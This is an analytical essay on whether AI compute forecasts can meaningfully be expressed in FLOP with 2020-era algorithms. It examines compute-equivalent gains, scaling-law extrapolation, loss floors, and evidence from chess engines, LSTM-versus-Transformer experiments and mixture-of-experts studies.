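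The strict reading needs far less text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, data grow only as C^0.27, so scaling up from GPT-3 to 1e30 FLOP gives about 17 trillion tokens. The model would have 10 quadrillion parameters, or nearly 600 per token. But the published formulas contradict each other at this size. The compute formula predicts a loss of about 0.83, while the data formula implies that no model trained on 17 trillion tokens could get below about 1.12. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually but didn't publish a recipe for what to do then, so the 2020 recipe, taken literally, ends well before 1e30 FLOP.

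Cotra avoids the shortage by assuming that the researchers have the data they need. This simplification is reasonable for a forecast about compute, but it means her unit doesn't describe what anyone could have done in 2020 with compute and time alone.

### Distillation and stronger teachers

Some of today's training data comes from other AI models. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Byrnes argues that this is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. As the best models improve, developers can distil them into small models that perform as well as much larger ones used to.

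Distillation predates 2020. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute. So the technique is available on any reading of the counterfactual, but the strong teachers are not. A commenter on the essay objected that inventing distillation should produce a single jump in efficiency, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets developers reach the same test scores with a smaller student, so the compute needed for any given score keeps falling. If he is right, part of the measured progress depends on having larger models, and knowing the technique would not have been enough to achieve it in 2020.

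The imagined researchers could train a strong teacher themselves, but then its compute should count towards the total. Developers usually report only the student's. Suppose a student trained with 1e24 FLOP matches a teacher that took 1e26. The student looks 100 times as efficient, yet the developers needed at least 1.01e26 FLOP to produce it from nothing. They also can't apply the factor of 100 to their largest run and claim 1e28 FLOP of effective compute, because they have no teacher at that level. Epoch AI likewise notes in a footnote that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones.

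### Post-training and thinking time

After pre-training, the main phase of training on text, developers train a model further to make it more useful. This post-training has changed a great deal since 2020, but some of the ideas behind it already existed then. In July 2020, Cotra sketched two approaches that resemble what developers later did. For customer service, developers would train a model first on general text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally by reinforcement learning, which would use people's ratings to reward good behaviour. For programming, she suggested rewarding a model when its code runs without errors and passes automatic tests.

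A strict reading is hard to apply to cases like this, because researchers had published the ideas but not a recipe for using them on a large language model. Epoch AI suspects that training on human ratings and training for reasoning would both have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. On the loose reading, researchers with much larger models would have had good reason to try both kinds of training.

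Reasoning models raise a further difficulty, because part of their advantage comes from compute that developers spend after training. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated what the advantage is worth in training compute. They fitted a curve to the test scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models at different amounts of pre-training compute, found the amount at which the curve matched o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. For Anthropic's Claude models, they found gains of 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

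The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model in the comparison, wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when Ho and Berg turned on extended thinking. Because they could also turn it off, they were able to divide the gain into two roughly equal parts, one from the training and one from the extended thinking. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each part is a factor of about three.

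A separate October 2025 analysis of the same models attributes more of the improvement in scores to reasoning. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. When the analysis compared answers of equal length, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement, depending on the test.

Training compute is a poor unit for this kind of gain. A model is trained once, but thinking uses compute every time it answers a question. Suppose a reasoning model is trained with 1e25 FLOP, and assume Ho and Berg's even split. Its effective compute is about 3e25 FLOP with extended thinking off and 1e26 with it on, even though the model is the same. A longer limit on thinking would give another figure. The gain also varies by task, and about a tenth of the tests that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement.

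Developers could also have had a 2020 model write many answers and picked the best, so it's unfair to give only the newer model extra time. A forecaster can deal with this by stating how much compute each model may use per answer, much as Davidson does for his training requirement. This doesn't solve the shortage of training text. Ho and Berg note that when the gain is very large, the pre-training run it implies may be "a purely fictional hypothetical", since there isn't enough data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025. Developers could fill the gap with AI-written text, but this would probably change how performance scales.

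The table shows what the imagined developers have under each reading. It lists Cotra's version separately because her assumption about data makes such a big difference.

| Ingredient | Strict reading | Loose reading, with the data of 2020 | Loose reading, with data supplied (Cotra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and optimizer | Published by 2020 | Published by 2020, plus 2 to 5 years of improvements | Published by 2020, plus 2 to 5 years of improvements |
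| Split between model size and data | Kaplan and colleagues' rule | Chinchilla's split, as far as the text allows | Chinchilla's split |
| Training data | Text collections of 2020 | Whatever researchers could collect and filter in the period | As much as the run needs |
| Teachers for distillation | Models of 2020, such as GPT-3 | Any model the researchers train, if its compute counts | Any model the researchers train, if its compute counts |
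| Post-training | Published techniques only | Training on human ratings, and possibly for reasoning | Training on human ratings, and possibly for reasoning |
| Thinking time | Forecaster must specify | Forecaster must specify | Forecaster must specify |

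## When does one base-year FLOP equal a fixed number of today's FLOP?

A forecaster who multiplies 1e25 physical FLOP by ten to get 1e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms assumes that the factor of ten applies to a run of that size. Forecasters usually measure such factors on models far smaller than those they forecast, so they also need the factor to stay the same as runs grow. The scaling curves of the old and new methods determine whether it does.

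### Measuring the gain

The factor is the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with the old method and compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method and the same compute C, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to match the new model.
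4. Divide C′ by C.

If C is 1e22 FLOP and C′ is 5e22 FLOP, the gain is a factor of 5. If the old method is from 2020, C′ is the new model's size in FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Both methods must use compute as efficiently as possible, because a wasteful baseline distorts the result. Davidson and colleagues think they overestimated the gain from asking a model to reason step by step. The largest model in their comparison, PaLM, was undertrained, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

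Step 3 usually requires a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss floor, and the rest is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. A sets the size of that part, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks. If a is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about 21% of it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, since the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

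Solving the formula for compute gives what the old method needs to reach a loss of L:

C_old = (A_old / (L − E_old))^(1/a_old)

To find the gain, a forecaster puts the new model's loss into this formula and divides the answer by the new model's compute. The examples below use invented round numbers.

### When the factor is constant

Suppose that the loss after training with C FLOP is 2.0 + A / C^0.1 for both methods, but A is 120 for the old method and 100 for the new one. With 1e20 FLOP, the new method reaches a loss of 3.0. The old method needs (120 / 1.0)^10, or about 6.2e20 FLOP, to match it. With 1e30 FLOP, the new method reaches 2.1, and the old one needs about 6.2e30 FLOP, which is again about 6.2 times as much.

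The ratio is the same each time because the floor and the new method's compute cancel out:

C_old / C_new = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a) = 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2

One FLOP with the new method therefore equals 6.2 FLOP with the old method at every scale, so a forecaster can measure the factor on small models and apply it to large ones. If the forecaster subtracts the floor and plots both curves on logarithmic axes, the curves become parallel straight lines, and the horizontal distance between them gives the gain.

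A modest improvement in A is equivalent to a large increase in compute because the exponent is small. The same 1.2-fold difference in A would be equivalent to a 2.5-fold increase in compute if the exponent were 0.2, and a 38-fold increase if it were 0.05.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) gives the same result for data. If two training recipes have the same floor and exponent, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's data to match it, however much data there is.

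Some estimates of progress assume this condition. *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats each year's improvements as multiplying the effective size of the model and its dataset, and keeps the exponents fixed. The paper also tries versions in which the exponents differ or change over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as the main version, so the historical data do not clearly show whether the factor is constant or changing.

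### When the exponents differ

Now suppose that the floors are equal but the new method has an exponent of 0.12, while the old one still has 0.1. The old method's compute becomes

C_old = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_old) × C_new^(a_new / a_old)

The ratio of the exponents is 1.2, so the compute the old method needs to match the new one grows as the 1.2th power of the new method's compute. If A is 100 for the old method and about 251 for the new one, the two perform equally well at 1e20 FLOP. A new model trained with 1e25 FLOP matches an old one trained with 1e26, a gain of 10, and a new model trained with 1e30 matches an old one trained with 1e32, a gain of 100. Below 1e20 FLOP the new method is worse, so researchers who tested it only on small models would reject it.

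Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a more dramatic hypothetical example, in which an improvement is worth a factor of 2 at 1e15 FLOP and 1,000 at 1e25. Researchers need to measure a scale-independent improvement only once, but they have to test a scale-dependent one at many scales. The gain can also shrink as compute increases. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps at small amounts of compute but that, with enough compute, it's best not to filter at all.

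*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single gain with a CEG function, f. If the old method is trained with compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with compute C / f(C). The paper calls the value of f at a given scale a CEG multiplier.

This function takes the old method's compute as its input, whereas the four steps start from the new method's. Davidson and colleagues note that one could equally well define the gain as how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same performance, and that the two definitions disagree if the gain varies with scale. In the example, the old method would need ten times as much compute to match a new model trained with 1e25 FLOP, but the new method would need only 6.8 times less compute to match an old model trained with 1e25 FLOP. The numbers differ because they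 describe different levels of performance.

The difference becomes large when a forecaster applies a gain measured on present models to a much larger training requirement. Suppose the requirement is 1e36 FLOP with the old method, and the forecaster has measured a gain of 10 on a new model trained with 1e25 FLOP. Dividing by 10 gives 1e35. But in this example the gain at the required level of performance is over 460, so the correct answer is about 2e33. The forecaster would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about 46.

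Converting between old and new FLOP also changes the number of orders of magnitude in a gap. The step from 1e25 to 1e30 FLOP with the new method is five orders of magnitude, but the equivalent step with the old method, from 1e26 to 1e32, is six. By the same conversion, a gap of four orders of magnitude in old FLOP, like the one in Davidson's 2023 forecast, would be 3.3 in new FLOP. The speed at which developers cross the gap changes by the same factor, so the conversion causes an error only if the forecaster measures the gap in one unit and the speed in the other.

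It can also make progress appear where there is none. Suppose developers keep using the new method, make no further algorithmic improvements, and increase their compute tenfold each year. Measured in FLOP with the old method, their effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster who subtracts the growth in physical compute is left with 0.2 orders of magnitude, which looks like a 58% annual improvement in algorithms.

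Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a projected series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute each year. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, which was common in language models before the Transformer, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers. The rate of progress in "effective compute" therefore depends on the reference algorithm as well as on what researchers have discovered.

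A gain can vary with compute without following a power law. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute between model size and data with Chinchilla's. The formula gives a gain of about 5x at 1e15 FLOP, close to 1x at 1e18, and about 18x at 1e24, because the two splits are nearly equivalent around 1e18 FLOP and differ more at smaller and larger scales.

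Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simpler model, which they present as an extreme case. In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them:

capability = (algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller) × training compute

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the old algorithms have a quality of 1,000 and the new ones 100,000. At a compute of 10,000, the new algorithms produce a capability of 100 million. The old ones would need a compute of 100,000 to match that, so the gain is 10. At a compute of 100,000 the gain reaches 100, and it stays there for larger runs. Someone would therefore expect the gain to keep growing if they measured it only on smaller runs, or think it had always been constant if they measured it only on larger ones.

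### When the floors differ

If both methods have the same floor, the old one can always match the new one with enough compute, though the amount may be enormous. This is not true if the old method's floor is higher. Suppose the old method levels off at 2.0 and the new one at 1.9, and both have an exponent of 0.1 and an A of 100. The new method reaches 2.0 at 10^30 FLOP, and from that point on, no amount of compute lets the old method match it.

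| Target loss | Compute with the new method | Compute with the old method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 1e27 | 1e30 | about 1,000 |
| 2.05 | 2e28 | 1e33 | about 59,000 |
| 2.01 | 4e29 | 1e40 | 3e10 |
| 2.001 | 9e29 | 1e50 | 1e20 |
| 2.00 | 1e30 | No amount is enough | None |

The compute required by the old method rises so steeply because it depends on the distance between the target and the floor of 2.0. Moving the target from 2.10 to 2.05 halves that distance and takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute. Moving it from 2.10 to 2.01 reduces the distance tenfold and takes 10^10 times as much. The formula for C_old has no solution for targets at or below 2.0.

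The new method behaves normally in this range. The compute it needs increases about a thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and a developer who has reached 2.001 needs only about 10% more to reach 2.00. Meanwhile, the equivalent in old FLOP goes from 1e50 to undefined.

Gundlach and colleagues list this as an edge case of their definition. If an algorithm's performance plateaus, the CEG function may be undefined at some levels of performance because, informally, the algorithm would need "infinite" compute to reach them. In the example, the conversion fails only from new compute to old. Every old model has a loss above 2.0, and the new method can match any of them with less than 1e30 FLOP. New models trained with more compute than that have no old counterpart, and they are the ones a forecaster might want to express in the old unit.

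Two methods may have the same floor. Part of any language model's loss comes from the text itself, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. Gundlach and colleagues treat the floor as a property of the text that should be the same for all models, so they use one value for every method they compare. If they are right, and both methods could get arbitrarily close to that floor, the old method could match any loss the new one reaches.

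But a method's loss can level off above the limit set by the text, for instance because the method runs out of data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula in which any finite dataset has a higher floor, which even infinite compute can't get below. Kim and colleagues estimated such floors for several recipes that all used the same 200 million tokens. When they increased the size of a single, carefully tuned model, the loss approached 3.43. When they also averaged the outputs of many such models, it approached 3.17. Averaging can therefore reach a loss of 3.3 with finite compute, but a larger single model would never reach it.

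Whether the unit has a value can therefore depend on what the forecaster holds fixed at the base year. This kind of floor could put the target out of reach if the imagined developers of 2020 have only the text available in 2020, but it disappears if they receive unlimited data, as Cotra assumes.

### Three ways the conversion can fail

When the gain varies with scale, a base-year figure still has a definite value, but no constant factor converts it to today's FLOP. The forecaster has to convert it with a function and state the level of performance at which any single gain applies. A constant may be a good enough approximation over a short range. In the example with different exponents, the gain changes by a factor of only 1.6 for each order of magnitude of compute, but a hundredfold over ten orders of magnitude.

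A figure can also be finite but physically absurd. An NVIDIA A100 performs about 1e22 FLOP in a year at full rated speed, so a billion of them would need about a billion years to perform 1e40 FLOP. A requirement of this size still has a mathematical meaning, and a forecaster can compare it with other requirements, but it doesn't describe a project that anyone could have carried out with 2020 methods.

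Such numbers are also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated floor. For a target of 2.01, the old method needs 1e40 FLOP if its floor is 2.00. If the floor is 1.99 and the other constants stay the same, it needs about 1e37, and if the floor is 2.01, no amount is enough. Kim and colleagues' estimates of the floor varied by up to 0.02 when they repeated the experiment with different random seeds. An extrapolation close to the floor therefore may not show whether the base-year figure is extremely large or doesn't exist.

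If the target is at or below the old method's floor, no amount of compute would let that method reach it, so the requirement in base-year FLOP has no finite value. It can be called "infinite" for convenience, but a forecaster can't multiply or divide an infinite requirement to get a useful answer in today's FLOP.

The gain can be huge or undefined even when the new method isn't much better in practice. At 1e30 FLOP, the methods in the table reach losses of 2.00 and 2.10, a difference of only 0.1, yet the gain is undefined. In the constant-factor example, the losses differed by 0.2 at 1e20 FLOP, but the gain was only 6.2. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a high gain in real tests may only mean that extra training compute does little for the old method.

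### Measures other than loss

All these examples compare methods by their loss. The choice of measure can affect both the size of the gain and whether there is one.

Rescaling a performance measure doesn't change how many of today's FLOP equal one base-year FLOP. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) rescales video game scores because they don't improve smoothly with compute. In the shooting game StarPilot, for example, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. The paper replaces the score with "intrinsic performance", the minimum compute that a family of models trained in a uniform way would need to reach that score. FLOP with 2020 algorithms is a measure of this kind, where the family is models trained with 2020 methods. Two models with the same score also have the same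 intrinsic performance, so the replacement smooths the curve without changing which models match.

The gain depends on how performance is measured if two models with the same loss can have different abilities. Suppose an old method can read only 2,000 words at a time and a new one can read a whole book. On short passages, the old method might need a fixed multiple of the new method's compute to reach the same loss. On an exam about events at opposite ends of a novel, the old method might level off at a low score however much compute it used, so no multiple would match the new method's higher scores.

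The gain from a real improvement also varies widely between tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and ratings. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many tests. They consider the highest figure too optimistic because it is based on the same kind of human judgement that the training was meant to satisfy.

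They gave no figure for some tasks. For example, researchers have connected language models to software and laboratory equipment so that the models can synthesise chemicals, which no language model can do on its own, whatever its size. Comparing a connected system with a larger model without these tools would therefore not be meaningful. Comparing two connected systems might be, but there was little data for doing so.

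*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, so the result depends less on any single test. But a forecast of transformative AI needs a gain measured by performance on real work, and Forethought notes that nobody has produced a clean function from compute to the gain measured by a finished system's performance.

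## What have experiments found about older methods at larger scale?

A forecaster who uses FLOP with 2020 algorithms needs to know how much compute an old method would take to reach a result that only newer methods have reached. Most experiments instead measure how much less compute a new method needs to match a result that an old method has already reached. If the savings grow with scale, these measurements are too low for the forecaster's purpose.

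### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown measured their factor of 44 in the usual way, at the older system's accuracy. Nobody scaled AlexNet up to the final accuracy of EfficientNet. They warn that 44 may strongly underestimate the progress, because AlexNet reached a score that no earlier system had, and they did not try to estimate how much compute the earlier systems would have needed to match it. They argue that such first-time achievements might represent efficiency gains of 100 times or more. For example, they consider scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. They guess that this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more.

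Their data also show that the choice of target matters a lot when the old method has nearly stopped improving. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes through the training images, then needed 28 more, almost a third of its total compute, to gain the last 0.3 percentage points and reach 79.1%. If Hernandez and Brown had chosen 78.8% as the target, the gain would have been 30-fold. AlexNet was a single network of fixed size, so its plateau doesn't show the limit of what researchers could have done with 2012 methods.

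*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* explains that the apparent importance of algorithms depends on the accuracy target. Early models can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so algorithms seem to matter less. With a hard target, algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best recent ones. An appendix estimates how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy has fallen, this time counting only a model's first guess, a measure on which AlexNet scores about 63%. For a target of 60%, the compute halves every 7.7 months, which is about a threefold improvement each year. For 84% it halves every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months. Taken literally, the 88% figure means about a 250,000-fold improvement each year. But the best models of the time scored slightly below 88% without extra training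 data, so that figure probably reflects a breakdown of the method rather than a rate of progress.

The paper's main model of progress treats accuracy as the product of two factors between 0 and 1:

accuracy = compute factor × data factor

Better algorithms act mainly on the compute factor, where each year's progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed amount. But the compute factor can't exceed 1, so the data factor sets a ceiling. With the paper's central estimates and the 1.28 million images in AlexNet's training set, the ceiling for 2012 methods is about 86%. The same formula gives the compute those methods would need to approach that ceiling.

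| Target accuracy | Compute with 2012 methods, relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 100,000 times |
| 85% | about 3e11 times |
| Above 86% | No amount is enough |

These numbers extrapolate the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, which the paper warns against. The uncertainty in the data term alone would put the ceiling anywhere from 77% to 91%. Still, in this case a formula fitted to real systems implies that no finite amount of compute would bring an old method to a score that newer systems have reached. Training on a thousand times as many images would raise the ceiling only to about 90%.

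### Chess engines

Chess programs are better suited to a direct test because many old ones still run, and running them takes little compute. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old engine needs to beat it. In Christiano's hypothetical result, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute. The first number would measure how much the software had improved at the task it was originally built for. The second, which corresponds to a base-year FLOP, would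 also include the benefit of having designed the new engine for bigger computers.

LessWrong forum user hippke (2021) tried the second match and described the results the same month in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. hippke first looked for a version of Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but versions from before 2001 could not communicate with modern testing software. The test instead used Rebel 6, from a series of programs that were among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. A recent version of Stockfish, one of the best modern engines, won all 1,000 games against it.

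It's hard to estimate from this result how much compute Rebel would need to equal Stockfish. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the results of their games. Rebel's rating on a 1990s computer was 1,129 points below Stockfish's, which implies about one draw in 2,199 games and losses in the rest. hippke estimated that collecting ten draws would take 15 days on an ordinary computer. Both engines also had the same thinking time on the same machine. This gave Rebel far more compute than it would have had in the 1990s, but Christiano asked about giving the old engine more compute than the new one. The match therefore shows that Rebel would need more compute than Stockfish, but not whether it would need a hundred times as much or a million.

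hippke got a clear answer for two engines closer in age. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35. This is a real measurement of an old method brought up to a new level of performance. hippke also compared good home computers from the two years and found that the newer one was about eight times as fast. Eight times the compute closed 189 points of a gap that was 379 points on a rating list of many engines, or 631 when versions of Stockfish played only each other. All the games were very fast, lasting 30 seconds or less, so the factor might be different for slower chess.

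In an earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke had tested the opposite case, a newer chess program with less computing power, by slowing down Stockfish 8. On a home computer from 1994, it would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in 1997. Better software reduced the computing power needed by between two and three orders of magnitude, but the gain was smaller on even older machines, because a very slow computer can't do much with any program.

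The gain can also change because chess engines improve less with each doubling of compute as they get stronger. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) plots this decline for Stockfish 8. In a discussion with Christiano, hippke put the benefit at 300 points per doubling on very slow machines, about 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and 30 after about ten doublings. Closing a gap of 379 points takes about 43 times as much compute at 70 points per doubling, and more than 6,000 times as much at 30.

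Chess also differs from training a model because the engines use this compute while playing and because the game is finite. A program that could search every line to the end would play perfectly, so the compute an old engine would need is finite in principle, even if no computer could ever supply it. A commenter on Christiano's post makes a stronger claim about Go. KataGo, a modern program, reaches a high amateur rank with almost no search, while older programs supposedly can't reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The commenter cites no test, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train KataGo's neural network.

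### From the LSTM to the Transformer

For language models, the best evidence comes from experiments with the LSTM, the standard design before the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can access each earlier token directly.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula to more than 200 published models, and its results imply that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find enough individual improvements to account for this estimate. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

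Most of the changes gave a gain of less than a factor of two. A newer way of representing word order gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, one of the simple operations inside the network, gave 1.17. Using the optimizer AdamW instead of a simpler one gave 1.67. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains were also smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four together, they measured a gain of 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one component at a time can therefore overstate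 the value of each improvement.

Other studies' rough estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (software that cuts text into tokens) brought the total to about 76. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and two kinds of Transformer with 1.6 to 29 million, a modern one and a "retro" one with the four post-2017 changes reversed. They trained all the models on text from the same web collection. For each family, they took the lowest loss (L) reached at each amount of compute (C) and fitted the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−a), with the loss floor E fixed at 1.9.

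| Family | A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM's exponent is much lower, so its curve and the Transformer's move apart as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a modern Transformer:

C_LSTM = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C_Transformer^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 9.4e-6 × C_Transformer^1.39

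| Transformer compute (FLOP) | Loss of both models | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 | 4.70 | 1.5e17 | about 15 |
| 1e19 | 3.37 | 2.2e21 | about 220 |
| 1e23 | 2.53 | 7.9e26 | about 8,000 |
| 1e26 | 2.23 | 1.2e31 | about 120,000 |

Only the first row is near the range of the experiments, and the others are extrapolations. The largest LSTM run used about 1e17 FLOP, with 40 training tokens per parameter.

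If the LSTM recipe were the base-year method, a modern training run of 1e26 FLOP would count as 1.2e31 base-year FLOP. A forecaster who measured the gain at 1e16 FLOP and assumed it stayed the same at larger scales would estimate 1.5e27, which is too low by a factor of about 7,600.

Gundlach and colleagues break down the total gain at 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's compute in 2023. At that scale they attribute a gain of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan and colleagues' rule for splitting compute between model size and data. Chinchilla's split adds a factor of 3.7, and all the improvements they treat as constant add about 2.6 together. The total is 3,360, or a little over a doubling each year since 2012. This is still 6.5 times less than 22,000, a gap they think better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements, or errors in the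 fitted exponents could explain. (Epoch AI and Forethought discuss an earlier version of the paper, which had totals above 20,000.)

The figure of 22,000 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, whose author also worked on that estimate, notes that the underlying formula treats all laboratories as equally advanced at any given time. Correcting for this could make estimated annual progress much slower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also used a single figure for the Transformer's gain, 7.2 (with a range from 3.3 to 45.7), across models of very different sizes. That figure can't be compared directly with a gain that grows from about 15 to thousands.

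In the table's fits, the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in Transformer compute. This growth produces the apparent 63% annual improvement in Gundlach and colleagues' projected series of models.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

In the experiments, the curves diverged but none plateaued. When Gundlach and colleagues let the loss floor vary instead of fixing it, the best-fitting value was close to 1.9 for all three families. If that is right, an LSTM could match any loss a Transformer reaches, given enough compute and text.

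But such small models give little evidence of where an LSTM's loss would level off. At 1e17 FLOP, the fitted LSTM curve is at a loss of about 4.8, far above any plausible floor. Suppose the LSTM's true floor were 2.2, the highest value that Gundlach and colleagues allowed in their fits, while the Transformer's was 1.9. A modern Transformer would reach a loss of 2.2 with about 3e26 FLOP, and with more compute it would reach losses that an LSTM couldn't match with any amount of compute. The runs also used passages of only 128 tokens, or roughly 90 words, so they can't show whether the LSTM's fixed-size summary becomes a more serious handicap on long documents.

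Even without a plateau, the size of the gain depends heavily on small differences in the exponents. The LSTM's and modern Transformer's exponents differ by 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this gap by 25%, or about 0.0065, while keeping the LSTM's loss at 1e16 FLOP the same, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. At 1e26 FLOP, the same change would put the LSTM-to-Transformer gain between about 5,000 and 5 million. A statistical error that large is unlikely, since the margin on each fitted exponent was only 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues expect more of the uncertainty to come from the choice of data, the assumed floor and model tuning.

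Tuning matters especially for the older method. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each family and found that LSTMs with one layer did better than those with two. They also left out dropout, a standard LSTM technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test on one small LSTM. But the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent. This is a problem for anyone who uses the loose reading of a base year, because an LSTM that nobody has tuned at large scale is closer to the strict reading.

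Some independent evidence suggests that the gain is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite another study that put the Transformer's advantage at a factor of 20 to 50 around 1e19 FLOP. Their own fits give about 220 for the modern Transformer at that scale, or about 130 for the retro one. Epoch AI, discussing the earlier version, called the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic and noted that the rate at which the gain grows might change with scale. The direction of the result seems much more certain than any particular number in the table, especially the numbers at 1e26 FLOP.

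### Mixture-of-experts models

Unlike an ordinary (dense) model, a mixture-of-experts model contains small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which are active for each token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models and counted them as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two larger studies to argue that this is probably too low and that the gain grows with compute.

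Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters and varied the size of the experts. According to their fitted formula, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1e20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. The formula gives a factor of more than 40 for budgets above 1e25 FLOP, which is far more compute than they used to train any of their models.

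Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They predicted that at 1e22 FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 3% of its experts would be over 7 times as compute-efficient as a dense model. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but a single pair of models can't show how quickly the gain grows with scale.

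The two studies' estimates differ widely. At 1e20 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula implies a gain of between 4 and 5, while Krajewski and colleagues report 20. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) explains its results with an even smaller figure at the same scale, a 40% saving, which is a gain of 1.7. The studies use different designs, so their results needn't agree exactly, but a forecaster could get very different conversions depending on which one they read. The estimates of growth are closer. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gain rises by about 26% in Tian and colleagues' study and roughly 15% in Krajewski and colleagues'. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows far faster than either.

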